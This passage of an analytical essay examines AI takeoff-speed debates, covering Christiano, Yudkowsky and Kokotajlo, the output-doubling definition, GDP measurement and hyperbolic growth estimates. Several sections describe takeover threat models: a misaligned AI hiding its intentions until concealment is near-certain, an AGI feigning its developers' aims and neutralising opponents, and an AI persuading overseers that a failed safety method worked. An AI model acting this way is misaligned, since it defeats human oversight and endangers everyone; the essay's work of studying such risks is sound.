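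He doubted there would be a general improvement across the economy, but he allowed for exceptions in lightly regulated businesses. Bitcoin grew enormously because it stayed ahead of regulators for long enough, and he could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry.

Christiano replied that he expected explosive growth to start in factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment, power lines and computer chips, not in housing or medicine. Some places would refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Ajeya Cotra added that AI could have large effects in chip design, manufacturing and logistics, which are mostly lightly regulated and out of customers' sight.

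Yudkowsky conceded that if AI sped up every stage of chip production, this would matter more for AI's self-improvement than he usually imagined. But the speedup could happen without raising total output much. If chip production is 2.5% of the world economy and quadruples, output rises by only 7.5%. Christiano's reply makes a boom in AI-related industry quite plausible, but for output to double in four years, the boom would have to spread far beyond chips or last long enough for chips to become a large part of the economy.

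### Precursors that do almost nothing

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would exist before the one that ends the world, but he denied that its effect would be only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but was producing hardly any power. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions.

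He read the gap between chimpanzees and humans the same way. Evolution selected human brains for tasks like chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains turned out to be able to build nuclear plants.

Christiano thought these examples looked more gradual when measured by their effects. The Wright Flyer needed a lot of improvement before aeroplanes mattered. The Manhattan Project took years and, by his figures, tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Even then, he said, the bomb would have needed a few more years and a few tens of billions more to become a significantly cheaper way of destroying things. He considered nuclear weapons the outer limit of how abrupt AI could plausibly be.

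He also expected trillions of dollars of investment to leave few large shortcuts in AI undiscovered. Yudkowsky answered that the money could easily be going to the wrong approaches, just as plenty of people were spending money on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane. He argued that somebody could spend $1 billion on the crucial approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

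A commenter raised the related objection that Christiano's prediction depends on how broadly one defines a field. Powered aeroplanes were an uncrowded field when the Wrights started, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in important fields people notice it and invest heavily before it overtakes the old one. That seems right for products that have to win customers, but it is less reassuring for a system that a laboratory uses mainly for its own research, since outsiders might not see it until late.

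### Just below and just above the threshold

The multiplication factor of a nuclear chain reaction is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if the factor is 0.999, but grows until something stops it if the factor is 1.001. A little more uranium is enough to get from one to the other, even though the physics is the same. Yudkowsky used this analogy to argue that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself within a month or even an hour.

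Suppose each improvement to an AI lets it find k more improvements by itself. One improvement made by people then leads to 1 + k + k² + … improvements in total, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1.

| Further improvements from each one (k) | Total from one human improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

As Yudkowsky said, there is a threshold, but it has warning signs, because when k is 0.9 progress is already ten times faster than people alone could manage. Whether anyone has time to act on those signs depends on how fast k rises. AI researchers will see an extraordinary acceleration if k takes five years to go from 0.5 to 1, but very little if it takes a week. We can't tell from the fission analogy which is more likely, and even a long acceleration in research might barely show up in world output.

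Christiano's main answer was the crossover argument, that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. With Cotra's help, he and Yudkowsky stated their disagreement precisely. Both accepted that an AI able to improve itself explosively over two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years earlier. Christiano guessed that the time needed would halve every year. At that rate it would take 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, so the slower system would have finished long before the faster one arrived. Yudkowsky expected the time to fall much faster.

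Yudkowsky still holds this view. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Probably." It says that human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, while the largest AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years. It also says that nobody knows where the thresholds are. Another tripling in size might be enough, or AI might need a new design and a decade of research.

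### Reasons to wait

Yudkowsky's point about partial concealment is that a misaligned AI would behave well for as long as it expected to get caught. This is also an argument for an abrupt end, because the AI would act once it was confident of hiding everything. Its behaviour would change suddenly even if its ability to conceal its actions improved smoothly.

If a takeover plan takes 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of escaping notice, the whole plan escapes notice only 36% of the time. At 99.9% a step, the plan escapes notice 98% of the time. A fairly small improvement in concealment turns a plan that would probably be caught into one that probably wouldn't, so there may be no small takeover attempts before the large one.

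Yudkowsky thought developers might also have reason to keep quiet about what their AI could do. If it could design impressive but not decisive nanotechnology, showing this off would attract unwelcome attention without making anyone safer.

Christiano's continuity argument, applied to concealment, suggests that some earlier AI would try something and fail, though only if it misjudged its chances.

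The concealment argument better explains why nobody would see an AI misbehave than why output would stay on trend. An AI that is waiting to misbehave can still write software and run warehouses, and being useful might help it avoid suspicion. Output would stay on trend only if the AI hid its abilities as well as its intentions, or if its developers kept it in the laboratory.

### Everything the test needs at once

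Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put these points together in a comment on the debate. He was explaining why Yudkowsky would give a slow takeoff much less than the 70% that Christiano gave it. For the four-year doubling to come first, Bensinger argued, all of the following have to happen:

- AI good enough to double world output becomes possible before the world ends.
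- That AI doesn't lead to superintelligence within four years.
- Nobody reaches superintelligence by some other route in the meantime.
- People choose to develop the intermediate AI.
- People use it to make large gains in many parts of the economy.
- Regulators let them.

He added that the first groups to have such AI might prefer doing basic research or working on safety to transforming the economy. Yudkowsky replied, "Affirmed." Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's probabilities were 5% for a slow takeoff, 80% for a fast one and 15% for something else. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a fast takeoff 70% in the intuitive sense but about 85% by the output definition, citing Bensinger's reasons for the difference.

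Long lists of conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. If the six conditions were independent, all of them would hold 12% of the time if each had a 70% chance, and 53% of the time if each had a 90% chance. But they are not independent. If investors are putting trillions of dollars into AI, people will probably build the intermediate systems, look for ways to profit from them and lobby for permission to use them, so the three conditions about people's choices could easily all hold or all fail.

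The same investment makes the second and third conditions *harder* to meet, because it brings superintelligence closer. The argument seems to depend mainly on those two. Four years is a long time for AI to be powerful enough to transform the economy without leading to anything much more powerful.

### What this does to the definition

If output grows by 3% a year until the day everyone dies, no four-year doubling has occurred, and Christiano's prediction is false. Whether the takeoff is fast depends on what counts as world output. If it includes whatever the AI builds afterwards, a one-year doubling follows and the takeoff is fast. If it includes only goods and services for people, there is no one-year doubling, and the definition doesn't classify the event.

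On the first reading, "fast takeoff" covers two different cases. In one, the economy grows by 40% in a year and narrowly misses the four-year doubling. In the other, economic statistics never show anything unusual. A forecaster who gives a fast takeoff a 40% chance could mean either. The minimum warning times worked out earlier don't apply to the second case, since they assume a takeoff that passes the test.

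A slow takeoff wouldn't have reassured Yudkowsky either. He said everyone would still die in a scenario where a language model persuades voters in rich countries to open their borders and allow more building, this doubles world output in four years, and AGI takes all four years to arrive.

### The bet on 10% growth

Christiano wanted to bet on something that would happen before the end. He complained that if a world-ending AI could come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should be coming out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky again pointed to bureaucracy, which could stop a powerful system from earning much money without stopping it from killing everyone. His answer is consistent, but it removes one of the easiest ways to check his theory in advance.

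The closest they came was Christiano's proposal of 10% growth in world output in a single year "before doom", which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He said his view didn't strictly rule out 10% growth, but that if AI had clearly caused it, he would accept that events looked much more like Christiano's prediction.

Christiano and Yudkowsky never settled the terms of the bet, because Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended, when nobody could pay him, while Christiano could win in any year. The bet also would not have decided the main question, since 10% annual growth raises output by only 46% in four years. Yudkowsky could have lost the bet and still been right that no four-year doubling would come first.

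Christiano said that slow growth in the AI industry, or AI that looked very capable but added little value, would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky said that once spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, events would start to look a little more like Christiano's world. He said spending of $10 trillion might be 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own.

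Christiano and Yudkowsky did eventually record forecasts on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8%, in a text quoted under the forecasting question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. His post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* lists Yudkowsky's forecast as 16%. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is modest evidence. It also concerns how fast AI improves at mathematics, and either man could have been wrong about that but right about output.

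### Does the conclusion need a fast takeoff?

By 2025, Yudkowsky's side was putting less weight on speed. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls extremely rapid self-improvement "decently likely", but states that the book's conclusion doesn't depend on it. The argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. Speed still matters for deciding when to act, because if AI might cross a threshold suddenly, waiting for it to match humans at every mental task could leave almost no time to respond.

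Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) defends the same position against Clara Collier's review of the book, which called an intelligence explosion essential to the book's case. Harms points out that the AI in the book's scenario can't improve itself much until after people have lost power. He compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid. Earlier spaceflight provides useful experience, but people get only one attempt because a miss is fatal.

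Collier conceded in a reply that she had used too extreme a term, but maintained that the scenario makes sense only if the first AGI is radically discontinuous with the systems before it. Without that discontinuity, she had argued in the review, people get more than one try. Harms agreed that experience with weaker systems would help, but denied that it amounts to practice with an AI strong enough to take over the world. If Harms is right, even a completed four-year doubling would not show that the danger had passed, because developers could spend those years learning from systems too weak to take over and then fail with the first one strong enough to do so.

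## The case that control could be lost before output accelerates

Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend because he expects a sudden end. Daniel Kokotajlo distrusts the output definition for a different reason. He thinks people could lose control of AI after years of obvious progress and alarm, but before economic growth picks up.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, the time after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come on the day a dangerous AI finishes training or goes into use, or years earlier if weaker systems have already sent events in a bad direction. Kokotajlo expected people to lose influence over an extended period rather than all at once.

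### Two effects with separate delays

Faster economic growth would be an effect of AI capability. Kokotajlo considered other possible causes, such as fusion power, space mining and 3D printing, and thought none of them likely to accelerate the world economy within about twenty years. A point of no return caused by AI would be an effect of AI capability too. But the two effects may require different capabilities, and each may take a different time to follow once AI has them:

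- Growth picks up when AI becomes able to raise it, plus the time that AI takes to spread through the economy.
- People lose control when AI becomes able to bring that about, plus the time it takes to do so.

The two dates will be close only if the capabilities arrive together and the delays are similar, or if the differences happen to cancel out. Kokotajlo put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the dates to be close.

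Suppose AI that can transform the economy arrives in 2028 but takes five years to spread, so growth picks up in 2033. AI that can take control arrives in 2031 and needs only one year to do so. People then lose control in 2032, a year before growth picks up. Christiano could therefore be right that weaker systems will come first, and output could still give no warning.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. But in a later review of the essay, he said that the point of no return would probably come first, and that most of the risk from AI lies in worlds where it does. He defined faster growth as about 9% a year or more, which is less than half the rate needed for a four-year doubling, so he was claiming that people would probably lose control before output showed even the early signs of a slow takeoff.

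### Ways to lose control first

Kokotajlo listed nine scenarios in which control could be lost before output accelerates, including a placeholder for any he had missed. Only one requires an abrupt takeoff, in which all the important skills arrive together.

An AI might take over through politics or war before it speeds up the whole economy, because the skills for takeover might be easier to develop. Takeover could also become affordable sooner, since new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A single AI that costs $1 million a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but AI has to be cheaper than people before it can replace them across the economy. Takeover might also be quicker than growth, which requires new products, new factories and competition with established companies. Kokotajlo noted that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. He later added Yudkowsky's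 point that regulation could hold back the economic effects until AI is powerful enough to get around it.

A misaligned AI might not need to take over anything if it can neutralise the people who would stop it, because delay would then work in its favour. Kokotajlo described them as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos", which was more accurate in 2020 than it is now. But neutralising them could still be fairly easy. If its developers' safety method had failed, the AI would only have to help convince the people in charge that the method had worked, and plenty of respected people would probably be saying so already.

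In other scenarios, people do the damage with AI that has no aims of its own:

- A company or government that dismisses the risk uses its AI to win the argument about safety.
- Persuasion tools make public debate so much worse that people can no longer solve the problem together.
- Somebody causes a global catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. Kokotajlo counted dozens of actors already capable of this, and none capable of accelerating world growth.
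- Rival superpowers keep their best AI research to themselves, so the technology for faster growth exists but nobody can buy it.

In the remaining scenario, research tools improve so quickly that a far more dangerous generation already exists by the time an earlier one has raised growth.

Bensinger's conditions for a slow takeoff all had to hold, whereas any one of these scenarios would be enough for control to be lost before output accelerates. But the scenarios are not independent, because most of them assume that the economy responds slowly to AI. If output rose within months of AI becoming useful, most of them would fail together.

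### Five conditions in place of a doubling

Kokotajlo proposed judging takeoff by what happens in the period leading up to the first major point at which people might lose control. The more of the following conditions hold in that period, the slower the takeoff:

- **Warning shots:** smaller failures, from which people can learn, come before any catastrophic one.
- **Heterogeneity:** the important AI systems are diverse, and not all adjusted copies of one model.
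- **Risk awareness:** everyone is alarmed about AI, and many more people worry about its risks.
- **Multipolarity:** many projects are making progress, so no small group is far ahead.
- **Craziness:** important things are happening fast, and new technology has made the strategic situation unfamiliar.

A reader suggested adding foreseeability, the condition that nobody builds an AI with some transformative ability while most influential people think this is very unlikely to happen within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea and considered a broader condition about how surprised people are.

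He expected these conditions to correlate only loosely with a slow takeoff by the output definition, and he gave an example of each kind of mismatch.

In the first scenario, takeoff is slow by the five conditions but fast by output. AI products are very profitable, warning shots have occurred, many developers are competing and everyone is alarmed. But new technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Somebody then builds an AGI that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and it quickly neutralises its opposition. Soon afterwards, AI research accelerates sharply. By the time the robots and self-driving cars of several years earlier have spread, far more powerful technology is available, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between.

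In the second, a government and a leading technology company take over the country's major computing centres and build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and predicting human behaviour, and it soon neutralises its opposition. The economy changes slowly because the AGI is so expensive and some restrictions still bind it. Output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow, but people lost control before this growth happened.

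This second example seems more damaging to the output definition, because the growth passes the test but comes too late to serve as a warning. A failed test would at least suggest that people had little warning.

Nobody can measure the five conditions precisely, and people may disagree about when the crucial period was, even afterwards. Kokotajlo still preferred them to a precise definition of the wrong thing. That choice is reasonable for planning but poor for settling a bet. In a version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* with replies to objections, Kokotajlo also accepted the market value of leading AI companies as a significantly better measure than output. Investors can respond to expected profits years before those profits add to output, though their expectations can be wrong.

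### Europe in 1700

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans and held ports and forts all along the coasts of Africa and Asia. In the year 1000, nobody could have known which culture, if any, would dominate the world. By 1700 the answer was fairly clear, and people elsewhere could do little to change it.

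Christiano compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo replied that, if so, people should expect something like the colonial conquests *before* growth accelerates. On his graph, world output in 1700 still appears to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The usual starting date for the Industrial Revolution is 1760, and growth became much faster only around 1850.

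One reader objected that growth was already extraordinary by 1700 and cited population figures, which roughly track output because living standards changed slowly then.

| Period | Population growth per year, UK | Population growth per year, world |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Even population growth of 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold over the 6,000 years before 1000 AD, while the usual estimates put the actual increase closer to 50-fold.

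Kokotajlo answered with estimates of world output, and argued that an observer would first have recognised a new kind of growth in 1700, after the point of no return had passed. But his figures also support the objection, because they imply that average growth rose from about 0.06% a year between the years 1 and 1000 to 0.10% between 1000 and 1500 and 0.27% between 1500 and 1700. Output was on its old trend in 1700 only if growth was already accelerating under that trend.

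At modern speeds, the reader said, the example would be like American output doubling in 15 years and then in seven, with observers agreeing only at the end of the second doubling that something had changed. The reader would not find this surprising. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between output and loss of control. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, since growth would presumably accelerate there first.

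The ancient part of the trend is too uncertain to help either side much. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* reports that every estimate for the year 1 in the Maddison Project, a standard collection of historical output data, comes from a single 2009 paper. That paper had only one wheat price for a century of Roman Egypt. Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on the colonial analogy, because it is hard to find anything in colonial history that corresponds to a failure of AI alignment.

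### How long output takes to respond

Christiano read Kokotajlo's argument and was not convinced. As Kokotajlo reports the conversation, Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. People could then deploy an AI system and accelerate the economy in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one.

In the example with dates, if AI takes one year to spread instead of five, growth picks up in 2029, two years before the AI that can take control exists and three years before people lose control. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long AI takes to spread.

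Past technologies give some reason to expect a long delay before output accelerates. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer, which affect most of the economy. Adopting these technologies requires costly restructuring, so at first they may reduce output, productivity and employment.

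Official figures can make this early slowdown look worse than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that companies adopting such a technology also have to invest in intangibles, such as new ways of working, and that national accounts miss much of this investment. As a result, the accounts understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later, when companies benefit from the investment. Correcting for intangibles related to computers raises American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official level.

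An error of that size could not hide a four-year doubling. An earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so over the next 13 years it widened by only about 0.3% a year. The time companies need to reorganise is a bigger problem for Christiano's view than the measurement error.

Some economists expect long delays with AI as well. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They are writing about growth, but if they are right, Kokotajlo's order of events becomes much more likely, because AI could progress explosively for a decade or more before output accelerated in the way he had in mind.

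Another objection is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so output should accelerate first. Kokotajlo replied that noticeably faster growth requires automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then AI might well be able to do what at least one of the dangerous scenarios requires.

Recent modelling suggests that the share may need to be even larger. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 only in the "extreme" scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Even that is too slow for output to double in four years. Jones and Tonetti explain that automation might raise growth this slowly because tasks depend on one another, so the tasks people still do limit total output even when machines do most of the work.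 But an AI trying to gain political influence might need to be good at only a few tasks.

### What a price index can register

Even if AI spreads quickly, output statistics may poorly reflect how much has changed, because statisticians use prices to combine very different goods into one number.

If AI makes half of a fixed $100 basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged, the basket costs $55. If AI makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50. The same income buys 1.82 baskets in the first case and 2.00 in the second. The technology that is a thousand times more effective looks only about 10% better, because the goods that did not get cheaper account for nearly all of the cost.

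The result also depends on which year's prices statisticians use. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) describes an economy that produces three units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. The price of brass then falls to $0.10, and brass production rises to 15 units. At the old prices, output has tripled, from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has grown by only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50.

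Wentworth concluded that growth in real output mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. American output has grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though a smartphone with an internet connection would have been worth a fortune at 1960 prices. If Wentworth is right, smooth output in the past is very weak evidence that AI progress will be smooth. Even after a huge jump in AI, output calculated at the new prices could look unremarkable in hindsight. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay concluded that output cannot serve as a warning, even in a slow takeoff.

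That claim is too strong for the statistics that most rich countries now publish. A commenter under *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* pointed out that the American statistics bureau uses chain-weighting, which in effect makes every year a base year. Statisticians compare each year with the one before, using prices from both, and then link the results. For the apples and brass, the usual compromise is to take the geometric mean of the two answers, which gives growth by a factor of 2.02. Wentworth acknowledged that under this method, dramatic progress in one industry raises total growth for a few years, until its products become too cheap to count for much. Those few years could be long enough for a four-year doubling of output.

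### Measured growth after full automation

Chain-weighted growth can fall even when a new good makes people better off, because it averages the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by how much people spend on it. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives an example in which food is the only good and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on quartets, so measured growth falls towards 1%, even though they have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music too.

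Full automation could have the same effect on a much larger scale. AI might make every existing good almost free while also inventing new goods that are harder to produce. If people moved their spending to the new goods, measured growth could stay low even while the economy's capacity to produce grew explosively.

Trammell also gives a strong argument for the opposite result. If robots can make everything, including more robots, and a constant share of output goes into making them, the economy grows at that share multiplied by the rate at which robots can reproduce. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so the limit on growth could be extremely high. Trammell's central case is that a fully automated economy would grow a million to ten million times faster than today's, but the middle half of the estimates runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate.

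Trammell also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, permanently holds growth below ten times today's rate. This brings the overall odds that growth never exceeds that level to about even. Ten times today's rate is a little over 30% a year, which doubles output in about two and a half years. An economy growing at that rate would complete a four-year doubling but never a one-year doubling, so Christiano's definition would not classify the takeoff.

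### When the figures come out

World output figures also arrive late. According to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the Fund publishes its full data twice a year, usually in April and October. Its shorter updates in January and July revise growth projections for selected economies only. The database has no monthly or quarterly figures and no inflation-adjusted world total in dollars, so checking for a doubling with it means compounding yearly growth rates.

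The figures can also change after publication, even when the IMF labels them "actual". When a country's data are incomplete, IMF staff use their own estimates. They calculate totals for groups of countries once they have data for 90% of the group by weight, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO) Database*.

If growth speeds up at the start of January, the first full edition after the end of that year appears in April of the next year, about 15 months later. If the interim is counted to the end of the first one-year doubling, a one-year interim would already be over by then. About seven months would remain of a 22-month interim, the minimum if growth never falls, and about 21 months of a three-year interim.

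The first annual figure would also understate the change, because it compares the whole year's output with the whole previous year's. If growth jumped from 3% to 10% on 1 January, that year's output would be only about 6.5% higher than the previous year's, similar to the growth in the 2021 rebound. If growth jumped to 41% instead, the first annual figure would be about 21%.

Growth of 80% would show up in national quarterly figures, company revenues and electricity use before the IMF reported it. The delay in reporting matters more when growth is 6% or 10%, because that is when observers most need reliable figures to tell the start of a takeoff from an unusually good year.

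## How quickly later doublings shrink, and what economic history shows

A takeoff that passes Christiano's test could go from yearly doublings of output to monthly ones in about three months or in two years, depending on how much shorter each doubling is than the one before. The best-known estimate from economic history points to the longer time, but it relies on poor data, and growth has not followed the estimated pattern since about 1960.

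### The arithmetic of hyperbolic growth

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. The simplest formula for this is

dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B),

where Y is output, s is a constant and B is the growth exponent. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, s × Y^B. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does.

Each time output doubles, growth becomes 2^B times as fast, so the next doubling takes r = 2^(−B) times as long. After a doubling that takes D years, the later ones take rD, r²D, r³D and so on, an endless series that adds up to a finite D × r/(1 − r) years. With B = 1, for example, all the doublings that follow a one-year doubling fit into the next twelve months, when the formula reaches infinite output.

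The test is easiest to apply by counting back from the moment output becomes infinite. A doubling that takes D years begins D/(1 − r) years before that moment and ends D × r/(1 − r) years before it. The four-year doubling therefore ends 4r/(1 − r) years before it, and the one-year doubling begins 1/(1 − r) years before it. The four-year doubling ends no later than the one-year doubling begins if r is at least a quarter, which means that B is at most 2. The wait between them is then (4r − 1)/(1 − r) years.

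| | B = 0.55 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| End of four-year doubling to start of one-year doubling | 5.5 years | 2 years | 0 |
| End of one-year doubling to start of a one-month doubling | 23 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| Growth of output during those months | 46-fold | 6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| End of one-year doubling to infinity | 26 months | 12 months | 4 months |

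All three columns show slow takeoffs. With B = 3, the one-year doubling would begin about seven months before the four-year doubling ended, so the takeoff would be fast.

The same condition applies to Christiano's other clauses. An eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling if B is at most 2, and this holds for any two doubling times in a four-to-one ratio, so on a smooth hyperbolic path the clauses either all hold or all fail.

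Such a path also gives much more notice than the 22-month minimum. When output is τ years from the date at which the formula makes it infinite, it is growing at a continuous rate of 1/(Bτ). Growth would reach 10% a year, which is plainly abnormal, about 16 years before the one-year doubling starts if B is 0.55, eight and a half years before if B is 1, and four years before if B is 2. If B is 2, monthly doublings would start only three months after the one-year doubling ends.

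### What stops output short of infinity

Real output can't become infinite, so the last row of the table describes only the formula. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) identifies three things that such a formula leaves out.

The first is delay. The formula treats innovation as an endless stream of tiny improvements that spread everywhere at once. Roodman thinks this may be accurate enough when the economy grows by 1% a year, but perhaps not when it grows by 1% an hour. The second is that people would change how much they consume and invest as their circumstances changed. The third is that production needs energy and natural resources. When Roodman simulated an economy that depletes its resources as it grows, output rose sharply and then collapsed to zero.

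These limits matter more for some columns than for others. With B = 0.55, output has to grow 46-fold between the end of the one-year doubling and the start of monthly doublings, so a shortage of energy or materials could easily slow growth before then. With B = 2, output has to grow only 1.7-fold, so a limit on the total size of the economy would hardly matter, though a limit on how fast it can grow could, because factories take time to build.

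Suppose B is 1 but growth stops accelerating when output is doubling every six months. After the one-year doubling, an eightfold rise in output then takes 18 months instead of the ten and a half that the formula gives, which is longer but still far short of decades. A limit would prevent a rapid last stage only if it took effect before or soon after the one-year doubling. Trammell gives a one-in-three chance to a limit of that kind, in which something in fixed supply permanently holds growth below ten times today's rate. In Trammell's central case, by contrast, a fully automated economy could grow far faster than one doubling a month.

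### Why growth might rise with size

The economic argument for hyperbolic growth is that economies invest some of their output in the things that produce more output. David Roodman, in an account of his work for the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year.

Over the first generation, people reinvest enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skill doubles output, and making technology twice as good doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. Reinvestment is then four times as large, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36, which is nine times its level a generation earlier.

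Technology makes the difference because everyone can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own workers and machines, but it can use the same inventions as the first.

In Roodman's example, x units of each input produce output Y = x², and each input grows at a rate proportional to Y. Output therefore grows at a rate proportional to Y^1.5, so B is 0.5. More generally, if doubling every input multiplies output by 2^n, B is 1 − 1/n, which is always below 1.

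That is a fairly strong reason to expect ordinary reinvestment to pass Christiano's test. For B to exceed 2 in Roodman's example, each doubling of technology would also have to let a dollar of investment buy more than eight times as many machines, workers and ideas. A fast takeoff is more likely to come from something the formula doesn't describe, such as a sudden change in how the economy works, or feedback within AI research that has little to do with total output.

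### Roodman's estimate

Researchers noticed the hyperbolic pattern in population before they looked for it in output. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking about the date, but the curve fit the past well. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had been slowing for more than half a century by that date.

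Roodman looked at world output instead. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living at subsistence on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total at 1990 prices, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He added randomness to the formula, so that a plague or an early invention affects all later growth. In some of his simulated histories, the economy takes off thousands of years early, while in others it still has not done so by the year 5000.

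His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Different choices of data change it, but not by much:

- With annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, B falls to 0.43.
- With decade figures and a series that goes back to one million BCE, it rises to 0.63.
- Dividing the earliest figures by about 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, gives 0.49. Multiplying them instead gives 0.62.

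For B between 0.43 and 0.63, the formula has output reaching infinity 22 to 35 months after the end of the one-year doubling. A simpler analysis, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, implies a B of 0.5 to 0.75.

Estimates for other quantities are higher. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 figures for population are between 1.0 and 1.2, although Roodman's method gives about half that. For output per person, Roodman's estimate is 1.7, with a standard error of 0.34, so 2 is within one standard error. But that model fits history badly, because output per person becomes infinite by 6600 BCE in its median simulation.

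The standard error of 0.05 measures uncertainty only if the model is right, and there are signs that it is not. Starting from output in 2019, the preferred version puts the median date at which output becomes infinite at 2047, and the chance that output never explodes at about one in 10^69, which is more confidence than anyone should have about the world economy. The model's predictions also miss parts of the historical record. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. Repeating the exercise for later dates, he found that output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low since 1990.

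### How much the early figures can show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the hypothesis that economic growth followed a long hyperbolic trend, with the growth rate rising in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it.

Garfinkel's main objection was to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological evidence that economists had apparently not used before, and thought the better-founded datasets were weakly in tension with the hypothesis. Everyone agrees that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thought this could just as well have been a one-off change as the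 continuation of a trend thousands of years old.

In reply, Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. The apparent acceleration in that period could disappear if the population in the year 1 had been one and a half times the usual estimate, and the real errors could easily be larger. But he regarded this as the loss of one piece of evidence among several. Growth was much faster after 1500 than before, and he thought the data after 1500 fitted a gradual acceleration far better than a switch between steady rates. He also argued that a model with separate periods of steady growth has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

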